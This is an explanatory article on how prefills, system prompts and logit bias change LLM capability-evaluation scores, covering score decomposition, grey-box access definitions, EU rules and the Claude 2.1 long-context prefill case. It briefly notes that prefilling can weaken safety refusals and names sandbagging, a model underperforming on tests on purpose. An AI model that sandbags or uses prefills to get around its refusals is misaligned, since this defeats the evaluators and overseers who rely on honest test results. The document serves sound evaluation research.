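# Prefilling, system prompts and logit bias in tests of what AI models can do

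## How a model's answer is produced and scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google let outside users send text to their models over the internet and get back a continuation, usually an answer to a question. Some providers also let users write the opening words of the answer for the model to continue (prefilling), set standing instructions that come before the conversation (a system prompt), or raise and lower the chance that the model picks particular words (logit bias).

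Prefilling, system prompts and logit bias can each change a model's test score without changing the model. A higher score may mean that the test now measures the model's real ability more accurately, that the grading software can parse answers it used to miss, or that the tester has given away part of the solution. Telling these cases apart takes some knowledge of how a model produces an answer and how a grader scores it.

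### Tokens, logits and the softmax

A model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For any sequence of tokens, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary: that token's logit, or raw score as the next token. Logits can be negative and don't add up to anything in particular, so a function called the softmax turns them into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the probability that it comes next is

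$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Only the gaps between logits matter. Adding 5 to all three changes nothing, and a gap of 1 always makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as the other.

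The software then picks a token. It can take the most probable one every time (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities. It appends the token to the sequence and repeats the computation on the longer sequence. This continues until the answer reaches a length limit or the software picks an end-of-sequence token, one of the reserved tokens that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes as carrying structure and no content.

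Every token therefore depends on all the text before it. For a starting text $x$, the probability of a whole answer $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is a product of such steps:

$$P(y_1, \dots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Nothing in this formula separates tokens that the model produced from tokens that somebody else put in its answer. Both are earlier text, and both shape what follows. (Whether a model can nevertheless recognise foreign words in its own answer is an empirical question.)

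### A chat as one string

A model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, whose software runs many openly available models, describes the conversion in its developers' guide *Chat templates*. The software joins the messages into one string and inserts control tokens to mark where each speaker's part begins and ends. In the guide's example, the system message instructs a small model, Zephyr-7B, to talk like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The string ends with the control token that opens the assistant's (the model's) part. The model continues from there and explains, in pirate dialect, that helicopters are not food. Without that last control token, some models continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

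An evaluator can act on this string before the conversation, inside the assistant's part, and on the logits:

| Stretch of the string, in order | Who normally writes it | What an evaluator can do there |
|---|---|---|
| System part: standing instructions | The developer of the application | Write a system prompt |
| User's part: the question | The user | Word the question |
| Assistant's part: first words of the answer | The model | Write a prefill |
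| Assistant's part: each token the model picks | The model | Add a logit bias before the pick |

The system prompt is ordinary text, but developers train models to give it more weight than a user's message. With a prefill, the software leaves out the control token that would close the assistant's part, so the model continues the unfinished answer. Logit bias changes the numbers that go into the softmax and adds no text.

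Many recent models write a reasoning trace before the answer. The trace has its own section within the assistant's turn, and Hugging Face warns that prefilling the answer closes this section before the model has written anything in it. An evaluator who uses a prefill only to tidy the answer's format may therefore also prevent the model from reasoning first.

Even a routine test involves choices about the system message and the start of the assistant's part that the scores don't show. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right, but its tests used the same chat layout. For one family of models, the software inserted a default system message describing the model as a helpful assistant. On arithmetic problems, the assistant's part began with a prefilled tag that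 opens a stretch of reasoning, and on programming problems it began empty.

The control tokens differ between model families, and Hugging Face notes that using the wrong ones makes a model perform drastically worse. The role these tokens assign can also affect a model's response. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) placed the same mistaken step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, under different role labels and kept everything else identical. Changing the label affected whether models openly flagged the error.

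### Capability evaluations and elicitation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it usually does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, formerly the AI Safety Institute) is a government body that runs such tests on advanced models. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* defines evaluations broadly, as assessing a system's capabilities with a range of techniques, including automated question sets.

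Evaluators use elicitation because a model can do more than it usually does. The term covers any method meant to make a model show its full ability. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists prompts that encourage the model to break a task into steps, tools such as a command line, picking the best of several answers, and setups in which copies of a model criticise each other's work. Prefills, system prompts and logit bias are smaller interventions of the same kind. Elicitation is now a normal part of testing. A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, places elicitation experiments in the design stage of an automated evaluation, before the evaluator writes the code and runs it.

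AISI argues for elicitation because a model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do the task, while a model that fails may still be able to. The test may be at fault, and a skilled or malicious user may later find a prompt or tool that the tester did not try. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as multiplying the training compute by five to twenty. On those figures, results from a test without elicitation could be closer to the abilities of an earlier model trained with much less compute than to those of the model being tested.

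The clearest measurements are for a different setting, the token budget, which limits how much text a model may produce while it works on a task. In 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported tests of models on cybersecurity tasks with small and large budgets. With 2.5 million tokens, the most advanced models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a person roughly 2 hours. With 50 million, they succeeded at the same rate on tasks that take roughly 14 hours. No model could finish one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, on a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from a larger budget than older ones did, so a test with a fixed budget misses more of what models can do as they improve.

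The effect is not universal, since every model levelled off within its usual budget on a set of medical questions. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that levelling off may reflect a cap on turns or a timeout in the test rather than a limit of the model. A score from a restrictive setup is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires signatories to test with at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods, which must minimise under-elicitation and match what potential misusers could do.

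### Splitting a score into its parts

Consider a test made up of questions with known answers. The model earns a point only if it attempts the question, the grader can read an answer in the response, and that answer is correct. The expected score is therefore a product:

$$\text{score} = P(\text{attempts}) \times P(\text{readable} \mid \text{attempts}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{readable})$$

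The vertical bar means "given that". The formula is the ordinary rule for a chain of conditions and requires no assumptions about models. Suppose a model attempts 90% of the questions, 70% of its attempts are readable, and 80% of the readable answers are correct. Its score is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, or 50.4%. Out of 1,000 questions, the model attempts 900, the grader can read 630 of the answers, and 504 of those are correct.

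Now suppose a setting gets the model to attempt every question in a readable form. If the 370 newly counted answers are correct as often as the other 630, the score rises to 80%, though the model has gained no knowledge.

The share of questions a model tries to answer can depend heavily on the prompt. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, questions about mostly obscure facts. It answered 97% of them when asked plainly, but 29% when the prompt invited it to reply "I don't know" if uncertain. For a small Llama model from Meta, the share fell from 96% to 0.2%. Models also decline questions on safety grounds, so the evaluator has to decide what the score should measure. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) observes that, in tests of how persuasively models write, counting a refusal as zero measures the model as deployed, while leaving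 refusals out measures how persuasive it is when it complies. Capability evaluations are mostly meant to measure the latter.

Whether a model's answer can be read depends as much on the grader as on the model. First-token scoring is a way to grade multiple-choice questions that needs little compute. The grader compares the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the answer and picks the most probable letter. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. If the model is about to write "I believe the answer is A", the probabilities of the letters at the first position are a poor guide to its choice. The model may also begin with "A" as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C", and the grader then records A instead of C.

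In another common method, the model writes a full response and software searches it for a fixed pattern. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 models on 15 tasks and told them to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. They then compared the pattern-matching grades with those of a language model that had read the responses. Human graders agreed with that language model 97.5% of the time. On mathematics problems, Llama-3 70B didn't follow the format in over 60% of its responses. Pattern matching lowered its accuracy on those problems by 30 points, 29 of them because the software found no answer to grade.

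In the same comparison, Google's Gemma-3 27B lost 29 points when it had to find an answer in a passage. The software could read nearly everything it wrote, but the model's wordier answers did not match the reference closely enough. In practice, the last factor in the formula is the chance that the grader *marks* an answer correct, so it also reflects the grader's mistakes.

Stronger models and better graders have made unreadable answers less common in simple formats. *EHR-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark for recruitment tasks, asked ten recent models for verdicts in JSON, a standard data format, and its software could read 97.8% to 100% of them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) used a language model to read other models' responses to cybersecurity questions, which extracted an answer from 99.98% of multiple-choice responses and 97.87% of open-ended ones. A failure by Gemini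 3 Flash, discussed below, shows that evaluators still can't assume answers will be readable.

The share of responses that a grader can read can also rise without an increase in correct answers. In *The Format Tax* (2026), software blocked every token that would have broken the required format. Across a group of openly available models, the share of valid responses rose from 55.7% to 92.2%, while the share of correct answers, ignoring format, fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. If validity and correctness were independent, the score from a grader that accepted only valid responses would have risen from about 32% to about 51%, even though the models did slightly worse on the problems.

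### Whether the newly counted answers are as good as the rest

The score rises from 50.4% to 80% only if the 370 newly counted answers are correct as often as the others. If $q$ is the share of the 370 that are correct, the new score is 0.504 + 0.37$q$. This is 80% when $q$ is 80%, but only 64% when $q$ is 36%.

*Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that look at images and judge whether a task in a simple grid world succeeded. At first, the grading software could read only 20.8% of the responses from Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the mean score was 0.168. A fix to the output raised the readable share to 99.3% and the score to 0.788. The score divided by the readable share was about 0.81 before the fix and 0.79 after it. The responses the software had missed were therefore about as good as those it had read, and nearly all of the gain came from making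 more responses readable.

The proviso fails badly for abstentions. Zong and colleagues made GPT-5 mini guess on the questions where it had said "I don't know". It was correct on 78% of the questions it had volunteered to answer and, by calculation from the published rates, on about 36% of those where it was forced to guess. Its accuracy over all the questions was about 48%, so 78% is far too high as a measure of its ability. Counting abstentions as wrong gives about 23%, which is too low. Park, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*, found a wider gap in a model that they had trained to abstain when its search results looked insufficient. It was correct on 53.84% of the questions it chose to answer and on 10.94% of those where they overrode its abstention.

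The difference probably arises because a model tends to abstain on harder questions, whereas a formatting error often has little to do with whether the answer is correct. The two can be related, since a long, hard calculation gives a model more chances both to make a mistake and to lose track of the format. Safety refusals depend more on a question's topic than on the model's confidence, which suggests that the withheld answers might be about as good as the rest, but none of these experiments tested this. An evaluator who has removed refusals or repaired a format should therefore grade the newly counted answers separately and not assume a value for $q$.

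### Information from the evaluator's own text

A score can thus rise because the model attempts more questions, because the grader can read more of its answers, or because more of the readable answers are correct. Correctness can improve for a good reason, such as the model having room to reason before answering. But the evaluator's own text may also contain information that helps with the answer, and the formula does not separate out this fourth source of gain.

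If a model knows nothing about the subject of a multiple-choice question with four options, it will guess correctly 25% of the time. If the evaluator starts the model's answer with a sentence that rules out two of the wrong options, it will guess correctly 50% of the time. This raises $P(\text{correct} \mid \text{readable})$, as better reasoning would, even though the gain came from the evaluator's sentence.

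*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) makes a similar distinction for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which may elicit an ability the model already has or teach it a new one. Accuracy does not cleanly separate the two, because either can raise a low score. The distinction matters for risk because people with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability with little data and computing power, but to teach a missing one they first need the information. The same reasoning applies to prompts and prefills. If a model can plan an attack only after the evaluator has supplied the crucial step, the result is weak evidence of how much the model would help someone who doesn't know that step. A capability evaluation therefore has to exclude gains that come from information the evaluator supplied, which is one reason AISI tells experimenters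 in its protocol to avoid data leakage.

What counts as outside help depends on whom the test is meant to represent. AISI also uses elicitation to model attackers with different levels of skill and knowledge. If a test is meant to measure what a trained chemist could do with the model, a prompt containing such a chemist's knowledge is part of the setup, provided that the evaluator discloses this and does not credit the model with that knowledge.

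On ordinary benchmarks, evaluators can mostly prevent added text from giving answers away by fixing one text in advance, such as "The correct option is:", and using it for every question. That text can't favour the correct answer to any particular question unless the answer key is lopsided. If "A" is correct most of the time, for example, text that nudges the model towards "A" could raise its score. General advice on method is less clear-cut, because a formula that half of the questions require is also information. When the text varies from question to question, the evaluator can run the test again without the questions, leaving only the answer options and the added text. If the model scores higher than it does on the options alone, the added text is giving answers away.

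## What counts as grey-box access

An evaluator can use a prefill or a logit bias only if the provider's interface allows it. Researchers classify such permissions as black-box, grey-box or white-box access. Whether prefilling, system prompts and logit bias count as grey-box access depends on the definition, and researchers define the term differently. These techniques seem to fit the category because they let an evaluator do more than ask the model questions, but much less than inspect its internals.

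### The definitions in use

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, took the terms "black-box", "grey-box" and "white-box" from security research and software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access is full access. It covers the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and gradients (which show how small changes inside the model would affect the result), and it lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is limited access to the model's inner workings, for example to some activations or to the probabilities from which the software draws tokens. Casper and colleagues say that grey-box access comes in many degrees. They also define "outside-the-box" access as access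 to information about how the developer built and deployed the system.

The usual example of grey-box access is access to log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the softmax outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) also uses this example, and compares black-box access to the way most people use ChatGPT. The levels are normally cumulative, so grey-box access includes everything in black-box access, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) states.

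*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer list of grey-box methods. They are fine-tuning on custom data, choosing how the software samples tokens, seeing log-probabilities, logits or activations, and seeing the responses of safety classifiers, which screen questions and answers. Casper and colleagues, by contrast, rule out fine-tuning at the grey-box level. Charnock and colleagues mention neither prefilling nor logit bias. They mention the deployed model's system prompt, but as information for the company to disclose, not as a kind of model access.

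A third definition comes from investigating incidents after they happen. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) define a grey-box investigator as one who has the material around the model, such as logs, the system prompts in force and records of the tools the model used, but none of the model's internals. In their example, a financial firm's AI assistant, built on another company's model, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can read its own prompts and logs, the model's provider can examine the weights, and an outside regulator sees only outputs. This definition is nearly the reverse of the one Casper and colleagues use, under which the firm has black-box access to the model plus some outside-the-box information. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their categories as coarse shorthand.

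### Reading and controlling

All of these lists mix permissions to read something internal with permissions to control something that an ordinary user can't. *Sketch-Guided Constrained Decoding for Boosting Blackbox Large Language Models without Logit Access* (2024) describes token probabilities as "read access" to the model's distribution over tokens and logit bias as "write access". Three of the five commercial models in its comparison offered both and the other two offered neither, which may be one reason people rarely distinguished between them.

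Reading log-probabilities lets an evaluator estimate the same behaviour more precisely, with fewer samples. A prefill or a logit bias changes the behaviour, so the score describes the model under that setting.

| Permission | What the evaluator can newly read | What the evaluator can newly control | Place in the scheme of Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | How probable the model rated tokens | Nothing | Grey-box |
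| Choice of sampling algorithm | Nothing | How the software picks tokens | Grey-box |
| Fine-tuning on custom data | Nothing | The weights, through training | Grey-box |
| Raw reasoning trace | Working that the provider may hide | Nothing | Black-box |
| Switching off safety classifiers | Nothing | The filters around the model | Black-box |
| Sight of the provider's system prompt | The instructions in force | Nothing | Information |
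| Prefill | Nothing | The first words of the answer | Absent |
| Logit bias | Nothing | The logits before each pick | Absent |

The rule that best fits Charnock and colleagues' list is that black-box access means text in and text out, whichever version of the model is running and whatever filters surround it. Access becomes grey-box when the evaluator sees or changes something in between. Being able to read or control more than an ordinary user can doesn't by itself make access grey-box. For instance, Charnock and colleagues count switching off the safety classifiers as black-box access, although an ordinary user can't do it. A prefill and a system prompt are text, so the rule would make them black-box.

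Logit bias would count as grey-box access. Their description of sampling control even includes adjusting "parameters that determine how tokens are selected", which fits logit bias. But that wording also fits temperature, a common setting that makes the choice of tokens more or less random, and few people would say that a customer who lowers the temperature has gained grey-box access.

### Four hard cases

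An evaluator who sets the system prompt through an ordinary paid account learns nothing from reading it, because the evaluator wrote it. Setting the prompt does give the evaluator control, but whether this goes beyond ordinary use depends on who counts as an ordinary user. Someone typing into a chat app can't edit the system prompt, whereas a developer with a paid account writes one routinely. Casper and colleagues would treat the prompt as one more input, and so would class this access as black-box. The evaluator technically has the system prompt in use, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun require, but learns nothing from it about anyone else's deployment.

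The hidden system prompt that a provider places in its own product is classified differently under each definition. Casper and colleagues treat it as a deployment detail, and therefore as outside-the-box. Charnock and colleagues count it as minimal information, while Dehghantanha and Homayoun include it in grey-box access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who sees the prompt may be able to tell whether a model fails on dangerous questions because it lacks the ability or because the prompt contains a safety instruction. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 chemistry questions and its hidden prompt forbids chemistry advice. Reading the prompt suggests a cause, but the evaluator has to remove the instruction and run the test again to find out how many of the 40 the model can answer.

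When a public interface offers prefilling, every customer can use it, and the interface returns no extra numbers. But prefilling lets an evaluator work out more from ordinary outputs. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) describes how to estimate a model's next-token probabilities when the provider doesn't return them, by drawing the next token $m$ times from the same context and counting the results. If 30 of 100 draws give a certain token, its estimated probability is 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. Without a prefill, this is easy only for the first token of an answer. To study what follows a particular ten-token opening, the evaluator would have to wait for the model to write that opening. If each of its tokens had a probability of one half, this would happen in about one answer in 1,024. A prefill supplies the opening every time. The result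 is still an estimate from outputs, and the paper calls this situation black-box.

Evaluators have used logit bias to get information about a model's probabilities, as well as to control its output. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), which tested how well models reason about what people think other people think, used the log-probabilities of words such as "true" and "false" from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The experimenters gave those words the maximum bias of 100 to make sure that they appeared in the response. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed that control over logit bias can be enough to reconstruct the hidden logits even when an interface returns no log-probabilities, though this takes more queries.

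### The argument that all three settings are grey-box

The argument can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Ordinary querying means sending a user's message and reading the reply.
2. Access that goes beyond ordinary querying but falls short of full access to the internals is grey-box.
3. System prompts, prefills and logit bias each act on something that a user's message can't reach: the standing instructions, the model's own turn and the logits.
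4. None of the three gives full access to the internals.
5. Therefore all three are grey-box access.

The usual objection is that premise 2 is false because the settings reveal nothing internal. Casper and colleagues define grey-box access as limited access to a system's inner workings, and all their examples are kinds of information. An evaluator who writes a system prompt or a prefill only supplies more text, and black-box access already allows evaluators to design inputs.

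One reply is that access to a model's internals has always included changing them as well as reading them. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning, which is a form of control, as white-box access. If white-box access includes full control of the internals, grey-box access should include partial control. This seems right, but it supports counting only logit bias as grey-box access, because logit bias changes numbers inside the process that produces the answer. The model handles a prefill or a system prompt as text, even if its training gives some of that text more weight.

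Evaluators can use logit bias to infer a model's logits, but that alone doesn't make it grey-box access. An evaluator can infer something about the internals from every output, as the counting method shows, so if such inferences were enough for grey-box access, no access would count as black-box.

Premise 1 doesn't define the ordinary user. If ordinary querying covers whatever any paying customer can do, then all three settings are black-box wherever they are public. If a provider then withdrew prefilling from customers but kept it for evaluators, it would become grey-box, even though the evaluators would be doing exactly what they did before. In recent usage, control over such settings is not enough to make access grey-box. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) adds a fixed set of biases across the whole vocabulary at every step, and calls this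 black-box because it needs no gradients and doesn't change the weights.

The argument therefore fails for system prompts and prefills on any definition that requires access to internals, but it is defensible for logit bias. It works for all three only if "grey-box" means control that the public lacks. An evaluator would do better to name the setting and say who else has it. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know an auditor's access and methods to interpret the results, and readers can't tell from the word "grey-box" alone whether the auditor looked at log-probabilities or wrote the start of every answer.

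### Access levels and the EU code

The labels have practical consequences because Charnock and colleagues use them to interpret European rules. They combine model access with information and time into three access levels, and match each level to a standard in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice:

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including raw reasoning traces and versions without safety training | Minimal, including the system prompt | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
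| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, sampling control, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Substantial, including sampling settings and evaluation methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tuning with a custom training objective | Comprehensive, including a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

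They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for step-changes or when the decision to release depends on the test. They think companies could already provide AL2. But none of the lists mentions prefilling, so a company could grant everything under AL1 and AL2 and still not let evaluators write the first words of an answer.

The Code is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). Signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues read the Code as making AL1 the minimum, but the full text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, only partly supports that reading. The Code requires "adequate access" for evaluation teams, including independent external ones. This covers,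 "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, reasoning traces and the model version with the fewest safety measures. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

Under that definition, whether access is adequate depends on the purpose of the test. If an evaluation of a serious risk needs logits, black-box access isn't adequate for it, even if no company provides more. Under the Code's opening principles, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that following best practice or the state of the art doesn't guarantee compliance. AL1 is therefore better read as a description of what companies commonly provide than as a level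 that is always enough.

The Future of Life Institute's text treats the system prompt as information, as Charnock and colleagues do. Evaluators receive it where appropriate, and the provider also includes it in its report to the EU's AI Office. The rules on model evaluations do not mention prefilling or logit bias, but the Code's duty to match the elicitation available to misusers is relevant to both. A test without prefilling may not meet that duty if anyone with an account can prefill the model's answers. The duty is a weaker reason to require prefilling if no outsider can use it, though providers must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The Code's examples of suitable elicitation techniques include fine-tuning, which an evaluator at AL1 cannot do.

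A later, binding rule explicitly covers both reading and controlling. *Article 92* of the AI Act lets the European Commission run its own evaluations of general-purpose models and request access to them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission may request, including source code, weights and access to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. The access can extend to everything the provider's own employees have, and providers must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

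Prefilling changes the opening of an answer, and logit bias changes the logits behind it. Both would plausibly count as modifying the system's state, so the Commission could probably demand them. The regulation requires each request to specify the technical means of access, so the Commission has a reason to name these settings. These powers cover only the Commission's evaluations and the experts it appoints. An evaluator hired by a provider still depends on the Code and on what the provider agrees to.

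## Prefilling: writing the start of the model's answer

A prefill, the pre-written start of a model's answer, can range from one character to several pages of reasoning. Developers mostly use prefills to control format. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a page from its older documentation, suggests starting the answer with a curly bracket so that the model skips any introduction and writes JSON. Evaluators also use prefills to get answers in a format that a grader can read. But a prefill can also make a model attempt questions that it would otherwise decline, or give it part of the solution.

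### How the model continues the text

In Anthropic's example, the developer sends two messages. The first is a user's question about the model's favourite colour. The second has the assistant's role and stops mid-sentence: "if I had to pick, it would be green because". Chat software such as Hugging Face's automatically treats a final message with the assistant's role as a prefill and leaves out its closing token. The model then computes the logits for the token after "because" as if it had written the earlier words itself, and every later token depends on both the question and the prefill.

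The model never gets to pick another colour. It will usually give a reason for green, because in its training text a reason is what follows such a sentence. (Some models can recognise that the words aren't theirs, and may then turn away from them.)

For a single question, the effect on the score follows from the ordinary rule for averaging over cases. If $o$ stands for a possible opening of the answer, then

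$$P(\text{correct}) = \sum_o P(o)\,P(\text{correct} \mid o)$$

A prefill can raise or lower a model's score, depending on which opening is used. Suppose a model opens with a direct answer 60% of the time and with a long hedge the other 40%. It is correct 80% of the time after a direct opening and 30% of the time after a hedge. Without a prefill, its chance of being correct is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%. Prefilling the direct opening raises this to 80%, and prefilling the hedge lowers it to 30%.

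The sum is less useful for predicting the score on a whole test, because a model may open directly mainly on the questions it finds easy. Its accuracy would then be higher after its own direct openings than after forced ones. The same problem came up with abstentions.

Evaluators also have to check whether the interface returns the prefill and whether it continues it. In *AuditBench* (2026), which compares methods for uncovering hidden behaviours in models, the testing tool returns the prefill joined to the model's continuation. If an interface returned only the continuation, a grader that searched for "The answer is" would miss that phrase if it was in the prefill. Other interfaces may accept an assistant message without continuing it. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) excluded GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash from its prefilling test because the experimenters couldn't verify that either interface would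 continue an unfinished answer.

Prefills can also be part of a benchmark's configuration. The documentation of lm-evaluation-harness, a program for running benchmarks, describes a setting that places text such as "The answer is:" directly after the token that opens the assistant's turn. Two groups can therefore report scores on the same questions even though only one of them used a prefill.

### Partial answers, partial reasoning and invented turns

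Prefills come in three forms, which leave the model different amounts of freedom.

A partial answer goes in the visible reply. It may set only the format, as "The correct option is:" does, or it may commit the model to a claim, as the sentence about green does. If the model normally reasons first, the partial answer may also end the reasoning section before the model has done any reasoning.

An evaluator can put a partial reasoning trace before the model's reply. The evaluator can leave the trace open, so that the model continues reasoning from that point, or close it, so that the model has to answer from what is there. The source of the trace affects what the score means. A trace from the model's own earlier attempt contains only what the model can produce by itself, but one from another model or a person may contain the solution.

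An invented earlier turn is a complete message that the evaluator attributes to the model earlier in the conversation. The message keeps its closing token, the user's next message follows, and the model then writes a new reply from the beginning. In terms of the formula, an invented turn changes the probabilities of the various openings but doesn't fix any of them. *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on training models to report hidden objectives, distinguishes a "prefilled response" from a "prefilled turn" and treats the prefilled turn as the weaker method. The experimenters used prefilled turns on OpenAI's models because OpenAI's interface, unlike Anthropic's, didn't support prefilled responses. They tested prefilled responses separately on Claude Sonnet 4 to estimate how much weaker prefilled turns were.

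A tester can instead ask the model, in the user's turn, to begin its answer in a certain way. The model still writes every word of the answer, so it may comply exactly, add a preamble or ignore the request. Asking raises the probability of the desired opening, perhaps nearly to 1 in a model that follows instructions well, while a prefill sets it to 1. For the models that Cappelletti and colleagues tested, an instruction to answer only with an option helped less reliably than a prefill. But asking works through any interface and doesn't cut off a reasoning trace.

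### Claude 2.1 and the out-of-place sentence

The best-known gain from a single prefill dates from December 2023. Anthropic had just released Claude 2.1, which could take in 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. A developer, Greg Kamradt, tested it by inserting a sentence that recommended eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park into a long document made up of Paul Graham's essays on startups. Claude 2.1 did badly when asked a question that only this sentence could answer.

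Anthropic replied with a post called *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1*. Willison (2023), in a note on the post, reported that the company had started the model's answer with "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". This raised the score on Anthropic's version of the test from 27% to 98%.

Anthropic said the model had been reluctant to answer, not unable to. *Claude fights back against "one weird trick"*, an issue of the AI Sidequest newsletter, quotes its explanation. Anthropic had trained Claude 2.1 on data meant to reduce inaccuracies, which included declining to answer when a document didn't contain enough information to justify an answer. It believed this training made the model less likely to rely on a single out-of-place sentence. The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context "prompt hack" shows the weirdness of LLMs* describes another of the company's examples, in which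 someone had inserted a line declaring 21 November "National Needle Hunting Day" into a legal text. Claude 2.1 wouldn't confirm the holiday when a user asked about it.

The Decoder presented the prefill as a remedy for a different problem, called "lost in the middle", in which models overlook information in the middle of a long text. If that were the main cause, the 27% would have reflected a real limit on what the model could find. Two facts support Anthropic's account. The prefill contained no hint of where the sentence was or what it said, yet with it the model found the sentence nearly every time. Claude 2.1 also didn't have the same trouble with sentences that belonged naturally in the document, although these were just as deep in the text.

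In the score formula, most of the gain therefore comes from $P(\text{attempts})$. If Claude 2.1 was correct 98% of the time when it tried, a score of 27% means it tried to answer about 28% of the questions. Some of the gain may come from $P(\text{correct})$, because the prefill also makes the model find and quote its evidence before answering. The Decoder reports that the prefill also helped with sentences that fit their context, which reluctance to answer from out-of-place sentences doesn't explain.

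The prefill also gave the model information, because it presupposed that the document contained a relevant sentence. That was true for every question in the test, but a user with a real document often doesn't know whether it contains one. The training that made Claude 2.1 reluctant was meant for cases where the answer is missing. To test whether the prefill makes the model better at working with documents, an evaluator would have to include questions the text doesn't answer and count how often the model quotes an irrelevant sentence anyway.

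Anthropic kept the opening sentence, slightly reworded, for later models. The *Claude 3 Model Card* explains that the sentence "improves recall by reducing refusals". By then the test had grown to include 30 possible pairs of hidden sentence and question and two collections of background documents. Claude 2.1 scored 94.5% on average, and Claude 3 Opus, then the company's strongest model, scored 99.4%. The *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* reports 99.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These scores show how well the models retrieve information once they have started looking for it, but not how often each would have answered without the opening sentence.

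A prefill need not stop a model from expressing doubts, as one reply from Claude 3 Opus shows. After the prefilled words, the model correctly quoted a sentence about the best pizza toppings. It then said that the sentence seemed out of place among documents on programming and startups, and that someone might have inserted it as a joke or to test whether the model was paying attention.

Prefilling can also weaken a model's safety refusals, which again raises $P(\text{attempts})$.

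### First-token scoring with and without a prefill

Cappelletti and colleagues measured more systematically how prefills affect multiple-choice scores. They tested eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on 14 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading, common sense, stories, science, mathematics and logic.

In the baseline condition, a model received the question and the options, and the grader used ordinary first-token scoring. In the prefilled condition, the assistant's turn began with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:", and the grader compared the option letters as candidates for the next token. Both conditions used the same questions and scoring rule.

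| Model | Average without prefill (%) | Average with prefill (%) | Published gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 73.3 | 75.1 | +1.8 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 73.2 | 75.6 | +2.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 70.6 | 73.6 | +3.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | 66.1 | 69.5 | +3.4 |
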